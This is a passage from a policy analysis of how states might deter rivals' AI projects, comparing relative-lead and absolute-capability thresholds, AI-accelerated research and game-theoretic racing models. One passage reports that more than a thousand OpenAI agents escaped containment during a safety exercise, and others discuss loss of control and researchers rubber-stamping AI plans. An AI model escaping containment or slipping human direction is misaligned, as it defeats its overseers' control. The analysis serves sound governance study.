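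Developers can also tune models to well-known tests, deliberately or by training on material that contains the answers. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used a set of tests it had committed to in advance, including private ones, and found that V4 was eight months behind. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's private software test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

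American developers do this too. SPAR compared 194 pairs of scores and found that developers' own figures were about five percentage points too high on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. Some of this error should cancel out when a government compares one developer's claims with another's, but not when it compares a rival's claims with the results of its own careful tests.

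A follower may have reasons to misrepresent its progress. Z.ai listed its shares in January 2026, and by July its market value had risen about tenfold to $65 billion, so it had a lot to gain from seeming close to the frontier. A government may also want to seem close, to attract customers or discourage a rival from pressing its advantage. But a follower that has threatened to attack once it is twelve months behind could gain by seeming further behind, because it could then demand that the leader slow down or justify an attack it already wanted to make. If it exaggerates its progress, the leader may cross the threshold while believing it is still well short of it. The leader has a strong reason to understate its lead.

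### How a steady gap becomes decisive

A gap that has stayed the same for years can grow very quickly if AI speeds up the leader's research and not the follower's. Let G₀ be the gap at the start, in months of progress at the ordinary pace. If the leader's research runs k times faster than usual, it makes k months of progress in each calendar month while the follower makes one. After t calendar months the gap is

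G(t) = G₀ + (k − 1)t

so it grows by k − 1 months each month, and reaches a trigger T after (T − G₀)/(k − 1) months. The table starts from a gap of eight months, with a trigger at twelve. The values of k are illustrations.

| Speed of the leader's research (k) | Time to reach the trigger | Gap after eight calendar months | Lag that release dates would show by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 8 months | 8 months |
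| 2 | 4 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 1 month | 40 months | 8 months |
| 10 | About 13 days | 80 months | 8 months |

The last column shows a serious weakness in the usual way of measuring the gap, which is to match the follower's newest model to an older American one and compare their release dates. This measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In this example, the follower needs eight months to reach the level the leader had when its research sped up. Until then, every new model from the follower will match one the leader had eight months earlier, however far ahead the leader has gone since. A deterrer relying on release dates would see no change while the gap grew tenfold.

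GLM-5.2 may be a mild case of this. Measured in time, it was only four months behind in cyber capability, but it scored 21% on a test of exploiting software flaws, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%.

A deterrer would do better to measure the difference in ability directly and convert it into months at a fixed pace. For example, Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points on its index, or four months. That suggests a pace of about two points a month, so a twelve-month gap would be about 24 points. The deterrer has to fix the pace in advance, because the same eight points would count as eight months if progress were half as fast. The tests must also be hard enough to show how good the leader's newest model is. If that model gets nearly everything right, the leader's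 measured lead will stop growing even if its real lead keeps growing.

The formula assumes that the follower's research doesn't speed up. If it runs j times faster than usual, the gap grows by only k − j months each month. With k at 2 and j at 1.5, the gap would take eight months to grow from eight months to twelve, instead of four. The follower can speed up by using AI in its own research and by learning from the leader's models. Such learning is one possible explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

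Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times faster if their models were equally good. The gap between them would then grow by 0.9 months each month, going from eight months to twelve in about four and a half months. It has not grown like this so far. Recent estimates of six to nine months are close to Epoch's average since 2023, so the follower must have been compensating for having less computing power. But Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research.

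### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI already does a lot of the engineering in AI research. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), a newsletter issue, argues that AI can automate a major part of this research and speeds up everyone who works on it. Part of its evidence comes from the evaluator METR, which estimates the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours by early 2026.

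The ability to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into faster research, because research also requires choosing problems, noticing odd results and judging which ideas are worth pursuing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a July 2026 study, tested those abilities. The researchers gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

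Two papers are a small sample, but a split between engineering and judgement would limit k. Suppose engineering takes up 60% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 46% as long, so research runs about 2.2 times faster. Even instant engineering would make research only 2.5 times faster, because people would still need the same time for everything else. To reach k = 10, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work. These percentages are illustrative, and a laboratory could gain more by running many cheap projects instead of a few carefully chosen ones. But if AI is much better at engineering than at judgement, a k of about 2 is more plausible for now than a k of 10.

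That could change quickly, since a small improvement in judgement might remove the main bottleneck. FutureSearch (2026) notes that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, and gives a roughly 30% chance that such a crossing will be reported by late 2027. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. A deterrer could watch ratings like these for early signs that k was about to rise, though the most useful evidence would be inside the leader's laboratories.

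### A sample rule

A follower might announce the following rule:

> We will disable any foreign AI project whose best system, released or not, is more than twelve months ahead of ours. To measure the lead, we will take the difference between the two systems' scores on a fixed set of private tests and convert it into months at the average pace of progress in 2026.

The leader could easily misread "twelve months" as calendar time. If it started level with the follower, its officials might believe they had at least a year, but with research running ten times faster than usual, it would reach the threshold in just under six weeks.

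If the follower keeps its "private tests" secret, the leader cannot check its own position, but publishing them would let developers tune models to them or deliberately do badly. The weight given to each subject also matters, since Kimi K3 could count as level with American models if the tests favoured coding, or far behind them if they favoured cyberattacks. The follower also cannot test an unreleased system unless it gets access from the leader or through spies, so it may in practice have to guess whether a system it cannot test has crossed a threshold that covers models "released or not".

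Measuring the lead against "our own best system" makes the threshold depend on which state announces the rule. China might be eight months behind the United States while a third country was three years behind, and several projects would already have crossed the threshold of a state with no frontier project. A delay in the follower's research could also trigger an attack, even though the leader might assume that only its own progress could do so. If the follower paused its research for four months after an accident, an eight-month gap would grow to twelve with no change in the leader's pace, which could cross the threshold. The follower would then have to attack a project that had done nothing new or admit to an unannounced exception.

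## Write and measure an absolute-capability threshold

A project can cross an absolute threshold only through its own progress, so a pause by the follower cannot trigger an attack. In exchange, the deterrer has to accept that the line applies to itself. If fully autonomous AI research is too dangerous for anyone, it is too dangerous for the deterrer's own laboratories and for its allies'. An American threshold would cover OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and also Mistral in France. A government might announce:

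> No AI system may design its successors without human researchers choosing what to try. We will stop any project of ours that breaks this rule and disable any foreign project that does, whoever owns it.

Private companies run the leading American projects, so Washington would probably need a new law to keep the first of these promises.

### An ability, an input or a list of traits

The sample rule's threshold is an ability, and Hendrycks and Khoja use the same one. They distinguish fully autonomous research from the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, sets the threshold a little earlier. He lists six abilities that should oblige a developer to have strong safeguards ready or delay. One is the ability to automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, and the other five concern chemical and biological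 weapons, cyberattacks and persuasion.

A threshold based on a dangerous ability targets the danger directly, but it requires a test for that ability. Karnofsky suggests pairing each ability with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For weapons, an AI might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that fails much easier tests is probably well below the threshold. If a model passes the limit eval, there is no practical way left to show that it is safe, and Karnofsky would assume that it may well have the ability.

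A government can instead limit what goes into a system, which is easier to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's technical governance team, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s' worth of chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, outside monitored sites. The limits would apply to both the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would be giving up its lead.

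A fixed limit of this kind gets weaker every year. Developers have historically needed about a third as much computing each year to reach a given ability, so after t years a training run of F operations can do what once took 3ᵗ × F. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed limit. On that trend, a developer could train an equally good model within the limit about 15 months later. A single invention can also weaken the limit suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the historical rate.

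Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and they hope to monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which is much less exact than counting chips.

A third approach is to ban systems that show warning signs. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define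 superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

The bill also covers systems that fall short of this definition. According to Reason's critical commentary *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "precursor" traits and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

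The Act is domestic legislation and threatens no other country, although it would direct the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. But a government could use the same list as its threshold for action abroad, and by passing the Act, Congress would already have imposed the self-restraint that an absolute threshold needs.

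### What a line needs in order to deter

The seven conditions for deterrence in MIRI's essay on MAIM come from David Abecassis, who also helped draft the agreement. One condition is that the rival must believe the deterrer can carry out its threat, which is harder to achieve with an absolute threshold than with a relative one. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. A delay may be enough for a follower that only wants to close a gap, but not for a government that wants nobody to reach a certain level, because a slower project still gets there. That government would have to repeat its attacks or use the delay to negotiate.

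Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is that it has no line that meets his three conditions for one, which are that the rival cannot avoid crossing it and that the deterrer can monitor it and communicate it. One reason is that AI gets better at research gradually. Suppose a government sets its threshold at AI that makes research five times faster. A rival starts at twice the normal speed, and each new release raises the speed by 10%. The rival crosses the line with its tenth release, and no single step looks like a reason to risk war. In principle, a number solves this problem, because the deterrer can act at five however small the last step was. But if its estimates could be 30% too high or too low, seven releases in a row would be too close to call. (These figures are illustrations.)

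AI abilities are also general, so a company that trains a model to be the best programmer in the world will probably make it better at AI research too, even if it doesn't mean to. A deterrer therefore can't easily permit better programming and forbid better AI research. Abecassis adds that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software. A rival might therefore cross the line by accident, and a threat can't prevent that if the rival doesn't know it is about to cross.

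Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training by training it further or giving it better tools and ways of organising its work. A model that an inspector finds well below the threshold in March might cross it by June without another large training run. This makes any threshold based on tests less reliable, and the problem is worse for one based on training FLOP, because some of these improvements need little extra computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan relies heavily on AI continuing to need large training runs, and they see early signs that this is changing, in models that gain ability by computing for longer when they answer.

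The FLOP limit does better on the other two difficulties. A training run either exceeds 10²⁴ operations or does not, and the limit covers general models without requiring anyone to specify which of their abilities are dangerous. Abecassis therefore recommends setting the threshold earlier, at chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centres. But a threshold that early would forbid a lot of harmless work. For example, it would have been illegal to train R1, which anyone can download.

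### What a rival can see

Even a well-written threshold is useless if the deterring state cannot tell who has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to expect mistakes. States will watch chips, computing power and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much, and they don't show up in satellite photographs. Breakthroughs may happen faster than intelligence agencies can report them. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some of them across several sites, so there is a lot to monitor. Finally, spying may itself provoke the rival, particularly because an agent who learns how far a project has got may also learn how to copy it.

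R1 illustrates the first of these. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using for comparable models, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A government that judged China by its chips would have missed it. Arnold also gives an example of the opposite mistake, in which Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to attack, when Beijing only wants to offer a national cloud computing service.

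False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 10 of 200 projects are over the threshold. Intelligence agencies recognise nine of them, but also raise the alarm over 10% of the other 190, which makes 19 false alarms. Only nine of the 28 alarms, about a third, are real. If a project over the threshold has a 40% chance of losing control and the others are safe, a project that sets off an alarm has about a 13% chance of losing control. The deterrer would have good reason to investigate, but the risk is far below the 40% at which an attack became worthwhile in the earlier example. These numbers are invented, but real alarms will usually be in the minority if few projects are over the threshold and the evidence is poor.

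Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will push states into allowing them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat. Abecassis thinks the deterrer might then threaten other targets to get its way, which looks more like blackmail. An absolute threshold offers a better solution because it restricts both sides. The deterrer can propose that each inspect the other, whereas a follower using a relative threshold is asking only the leader to accept inspections.

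### The defence of recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion is a usable threshold. Abecassis fears that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. If recursion turns out to be too late a threshold, they say, the inspections that states set up to watch for it could support an earlier one.

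They also argue that the line need not be exact. Laws often use words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people, and states can explain over time how they would react to particular developments. If talk fails, a state can use a small act of sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far. But they think a threat to sabotage anyone who builds "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI about as capable as a person at most tasks) would be too vague to guide anybody.

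A recursion would probably be visible, since thousands of AIs doing research need a lot of computing power. It would be harder to see whether humans were still in charge. A company could keep a few researchers to approve the AIs' plans, and as the plans became more numerous and harder to follow, those researchers might approve nearly all of them within seconds. The company would say that its staff directed the work, while a foreign government might say that a recursion had begun. Satellite pictures of the data centre would be consistent with both claims.

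The comparison with law is weaker than it looks for the same reason. The word "reasonable" works in a contract because a court can decide what it means, and both parties have to accept the decision. No court could settle whether a Chinese or American laboratory had automated its research. Each government would interpret the threshold itself, and would be tempted to apply it strictly to its rival and generously to its own companies. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on examples in advance, or by giving the decision to a body like the council in the MIRI draft, which the United States and China would run together.

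### Lines that are already in dispute

Governments and companies already disagree about whether AI has crossed lines like these. When they announced their bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". *Reason* points out that, if this is true, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories now use. But Google puts Gemini 4 Argon below its own thresholds for such research. Both statements may be defensible, depending on whether "automate" covers only the engineering or all of the research.

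"Greatly accelerate" is no easier to apply. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's use in research accounted for most of the increase. A cautious regulator might call that great acceleration, while a company might reserve the phrase for something like the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine.

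Another of the six traits is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and the bill's sponsors have a stronger case that AI has already crossed this threshold. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. If Washington adopted the six traits as its threshold for preventive action now, it would have to act first against an American company. It might also find that some Chinese projects had already crossed the threshold, and it would then have to attack them immediately or explain why it was not carrying out its threat. A state trying to deter a rival needs a threshold that the rival has not yet crossed, or at least a period in which the rival can move back below it.

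Self-assessment is a problem even for more specific dangers. Karnofsky quotes the biological weapons thresholds that three developers were using in 2024. Google's threshold covered a model that could "significantly" help a non-expert develop known biological threats, compared with other means. OpenAI asked whether a model gave "meaningfully improved" help to anyone with basic training in the field, or helped an expert create a new kind of threat. Anthropic asked whether access to a model would "substantially" increase the risk of catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks.

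A model that gave a biology student a little useful help might cross one of these lines and not the others. In each case the developer wrote the threshold, tested its own model and decided what the results meant. Karnofsky notes that the vague wording did little harm at the time, because models did so badly on easy tests that they fell below the thresholds on almost any reading. The wording matters much more once models pass those tests. A foreign government deciding whether to risk a war is unlikely to accept a developer's word that its model falls just below the line, especially when the developer would lose billions by deciding otherwise.

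### Why the deterrer has to stop too

Fear of losing control could not justify attacking an equally advanced project while continuing one's own, given the figures used earlier. The table compares this option with the deterrer's other options, assuming each project independently has a 40% chance of losing control. As before, the disaster counts as a loss of 100, and an attack counts as a loss of 20 and has a 50% chance of working. The table leaves out the risk of domination and the value of the AI that a state gives up by stopping.

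| What happens | Chance that at least one project loses control | Gain from the lower risk | Cost of attack | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both projects continue | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The deterrer attacks and continues its own project | 0.52 | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| The deterrer stops its own project and does not attack | 0.40 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| The deterrer stops its own project and attacks | 0.20 | 44 | 20 | 24 |
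| Both stop by agreement | 0 | 64 | 0 | 64 |

A state that feared only loss of control would do better to stop its own project than to attack its rival's, because stopping is certain to work and does not risk a war. It would do best by far under an agreement in which both states stopped.

Most governments fear more than loss of control, and one that stopped alone would also worry about being dominated. That worry makes its threat to attack more believable. Suppose that, once the deterrer has stopped, a rival that keeps control of its AI has a 25% chance of subjugating it. The total danger from the rival's project is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.55, and an attack is worth 0.5 × 0.55 × 100 = 27.5, more than the 20 the deterrer would lose by attacking. Restraint therefore helps meet another of Abecassis's conditions, the deterrer's will to act. A rival has little reason to believe a threat that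 would leave the deterrer worse off if carried out, and on these numbers a deterrer still running its own recursion would be worse off if it attacked.

Exempting an ally also reduces the value of attacking a rival. If a friendly country has a third project with the same 40% risk, the chance of at least one failure is 0.78. Disabling only the rival's project lowers that to 0.64, so the value of the attack falls from 12 to about 7.

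All of this assumes that the projects fail independently. Laboratories in different countries use similar methods, and a flaw in those methods might affect every project. In the extreme case, where either every project loses control or none does, stopping only one achieves nothing.

A deterrer might object that its own project is much safer than its rival's. If the rival's risk were 60%, the attack would be worth 0.5 × 100 × 0.6 × (1 − q), where q is the risk of the deterrer's own project, and it would be worthwhile only if q were below one-third. Most governments would believe they met that standard, though only some might actually meet it. To convince a rival, a government would have to let outsiders examine its laboratories, and it could offer that access in return for the same access to the rival's.

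## Work out the effect on racing

A state that knows what would provoke an attack can look for ways to race without provoking one. If the threshold is a relative lead, the state can keep building more powerful AI as long as its rivals keep up. An absolute threshold limits how powerful its AI can be, but allows any lead over rivals below that limit. How much racing either rule prevents depends on why states race, which several groups of researchers have tried to model.

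### Why states race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began this line of work. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, and when it is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

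Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as many precautions as this allows, so its safety, s, depends on how far behind the follower is. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles s to 0.4. If the two are level, the winner takes no precautions.

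A lead makes the race safer in this model because the leader can use it to take precautions, which counts against a relative-lead threshold. If followers attacked any project more than 0.3 ahead, then at maximum enmity no leader could take s above 0.3, and the chance of disaster would never fall below 70%. Enmity is highest where followers most fear subjugation, so the leader would lose room for caution where it needed that room most. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams usually add to the danger, and so does knowing one another's capabilities. For two teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one-half if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and two-thirds if both teams know both capabilities.

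Every team in that model races and chooses only how carefully. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models the choice to speed up. Two identical countries each pick a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is x, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

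A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off at the baseline pace. If, for illustration, A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so mutual restraint is stable when c is above 2. But mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is, because a country that slows down alone still bears c and lowers its chance of winning.

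Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until somebody builds AGI. In the meantime each earns ordinary returns from AI, which they write as C if both keep to the baseline and F for a country that accelerates alone. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and each country sticks to its choice, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

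Suppose the term in square brackets is 1, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, ordinary returns need to be only 0.11 higher under restraint than under acceleration. If the chance is 50%, they need to be 1 higher. Two countries might therefore hold back for years without any threats and then start racing as AGI came close, which is when a threshold would need to be effective.

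Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of disaster does nothing to stop a race that is already under way. Two states compete to deploy an AGI worth V. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise both states suffer ruin, at a cost of D each. The leader pays I to deploy it, and the follower gets a share S of its value. Their payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

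follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. A state prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), no matter how large D is. But the leader's payoff is positive only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". For example, if π is 0.6, I is 6, D is 60 and S is zero, each state rushes to deploy once V passes 10, although the leader's payoff is negative until V reaches 50. If D doubles, the second figure rises to 90 and the first stays at 10.

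The cancellation holds only if the rival will deploy anyway, at the same risk. If the rival would also wait, waiting avoids the disaster and D matters again. Tan accepts this, and describes the rival's acceleration as the default once a race has begun, whereas RAND's model covers the decision to begin one. The two models agree more than their conclusions suggest, because in RAND's too, a country won't slow down alone against an accelerating rival, however high the cost of disaster.

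Unlike the threat of disaster, a threat of sabotage falls only on the state that races. Tan makes a similar point about financial penalties and proposes that a state forfeit collateral if it deploys an uncertified system. In the example above, any penalty that imposes an expected loss of 24 on the leader alone would raise the value at which states rush from 10 to 50 and close the suicide region. Promising the follower a share of the prize has the same effect. With a share of 44%, neither state would rush until V reached 90, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two states together.

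Neither RAND nor Tan includes a gap between the rivals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put it back. A leader and a follower each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Pausing is safe but slow, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both states C, which can be much more than 1. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

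P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead and σ measures uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. From this they work out how large C must be before each state prefers to pause. If the follower is pausing, the leader pauses as well when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

For the follower, P replaces 1 − P. Since P is larger, the follower has to fear disaster more than the leader does before it will stop. The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ = 0.1 and shows which outcomes are stable at different values of C.

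| Leader's lead (Δ) | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Suppose both governments think losing control would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good. If one leads by 0.1 or 0.2, both pause. If they are level, they might also pause, but only if each trusts the other to do so, and otherwise they race. If they think losing control would be only twice as bad, level governments could still agree to pause, but a lead of 0.1 makes both race and a lead of 0.2 makes only the follower race. A relative-lead threshold keeps rivals close together, so on these figures it makes an agreed pause possible when governments are mildly afraid of losing control, but makes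 a pause less certain when they are very afraid.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. These are good evidence of growing concern, but we can't infer from them whether Washington or Beijing would put C at 2 or at 9. In Roussel and colleagues' model, evenly matched states might either race or pause if C is 2, but would both pause if it is 9. Other modellers leave disaster out of the payoff. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone must lose.

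### Both thresholds in one game

None of these models includes preventive action. A small game with illustrative payoffs shows what each threshold adds. Two equally capable states each choose either to hold (stay within both thresholds) or to race. If both hold, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 9 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 3, because neither wins clearly and both risk disaster.

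With no threat of attack, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 9 is more than 6 and 3 is more than 0. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses payoffs ranked in the same order (4, 3, 2 and 0) to set out the case for racing, which it then rejects.

Now suppose either state can attack the other's project. An attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and succeeds with probability 0.6. A holder that stops a racer gets 6, as if both had held, and the racer gets 1. If two racers stop each other, each gets 1. If an attack stops only one of two racers, the stopped state gets 0 and the other, now racing alone, gets 9.

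A state that races alone crosses both thresholds, because it pulls ahead and also reaches a dangerous level. The holder attacks under either rule, so the racer can expect

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2

This is less than the 6 it would get by holding, so mutual holding is stable under both rules. The holder expects 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 2.6 from acting and would get nothing by standing aside, so the racer has good reason to believe the threat.

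The rules differ when both states race. If they stay level, neither crosses the relative threshold, nobody attacks and each gets 3. Both cross the absolute threshold, so under that rule each attacks the other. Both attacks succeed with probability 0.36 and both fail with probability 0.16. Each state also has a 0.24 chance of being the only one left running and a 0.24 chance of being the only one stopped. Its expected payoff is

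0.36 × 1 + 0.24 × 9 + 0.24 × 0 + 0.16 × 3 − 1 = 2.0

| Rule | Hold, rival holds | Race, rival holds | Hold, rival races | Race, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 6 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Relative-lead threshold | 6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Absolute-capability threshold | 6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Under the relative rule, a state whose rival is racing gets 3 by racing and 2.6 by holding, so a race that has started will continue. Under the absolute rule, that state gets only 2.0 by racing, so each state would gain by dropping out, and mutual holding is the only stable outcome.

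The relative rule still helps a great deal, because it turns a prisoner's dilemma into the milder problem that RAND's authors call a coordination game. If a state thinks its rival will hold with probability q, it does better to hold when

6q + 2.6(1 − q) > 4.2q + 3(1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above about 0.18. It should race only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody has grounds for such certainty, partly because a state's own choices influence its rival's. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun. Tan, by contrast, takes the race as given. A Chinese official who read METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before might now side with Tan. The relative rule is therefore most useful if states adopt it before they are convinced that they are in a race, and it may already be late for that.

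The advantage of the absolute rule also depends on how often attacks succeed. With these payoffs, it ends a race that the relative rule would allow to continue only if attacks succeed between about 53% and 67% of the time. Below 37.5%, a side gains by racing alone, so neither rule deters anyone. Between 37.5% and 53%, both rules make mutual holding stable, but neither ends a race that has begun. Above 67%, a holder gains enough by attacking that both rules end the race. Other payoffs would move these cutoffs, but a government should not expect the choice of threshold to make up for an attack that rarely works.

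The figure of 3 for a race under the relative rule also assumes that two equal racers leave each other alone. A state that attacks an equal which does not strike back can expect 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 5.6, so each has a strong reason to attack even though the rule does not call for it. If both attack, each gets 2.0, as under the absolute rule. The race would then no longer be stable, but only because the states had not kept to the relative rule.

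Something else would have to deter attacks, mainly between equals. Raising the cost of all attacks above 3.6 would make it not worthwhile to attack an equal, but it would also make it not worthwhile to attack a lone racer, which removes the threat that made holding stable. One possibility is that a racer would strike back at the attacker's own project. This would not deter a state that is holding, because it has no such project to lose.

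### Whether an attack costs a racer anything

The threat works in the game because a state that holds gets 6, while a racer stopped by an attack gets 1. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the difference is so large. In a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that a state loses essentially the same thing, its AI programme, whether it halts development or is successfully attacked, so it may as well race and hope the attack fails.

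If a stopped racer gets 6 instead of 1, racing alone yields

0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2

which is more than the 6 from holding, so neither threshold deters. Even a perfect attack would not help, because a racer certain to be stopped would still end up no worse off than if it had held. MIRI's conditions for deterrence include a general version of this point, that the threat must outweigh what the rival stands to gain. In the game, with attacks succeeding 60% of the time, the threat meets this condition only if a stopped racer gets less than 4.

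Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats of sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to divert money and effort from research to protecting its project. If it also refused to negotiate or allow inspections, it would show its rivals that it was hostile, and they could justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race whatever the consequences if it expected this response.

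The cost of protection is a good answer only if protection doesn't work very well. Suppose again that a stopped racer gets 6. If protecting the project costs more than 1.2, racing alone is no longer worthwhile. But if protection also halves the chance of a successful attack, from 0.6 to 0.3, racing alone yields 8.1 before the cost of protection, so that cost would have to exceed 2.1 to make racing alone not worthwhile.

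A stronger reply is that Rehman and his colleagues compare an attack with giving up AI development, which a threshold need not require. If the threshold is fully autonomous AI research, a state that stays below it keeps its data centres, commercial products and human-led research. An attack could destroy much of this, so a state that raced and was stopped by an attack would be considerably worse off than one that stayed below the threshold. Under a relative-lead threshold, the leader keeps even more, because it only has to stop extending its lead.

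The objection is harder to answer when the threshold is strict. MIRI's draft agreement would forbid training runs that developers already carry out, so a state that complied would have less to lose in an attack. If such a limit cut the value of mutual holding from 6 to 4, a state would do better by racing alone even in the original game, where that is worth 4.2. This is a serious drawback of the early threshold that David Abecassis recommends, unless states fear losing control enough to value the restraint for its own sake.

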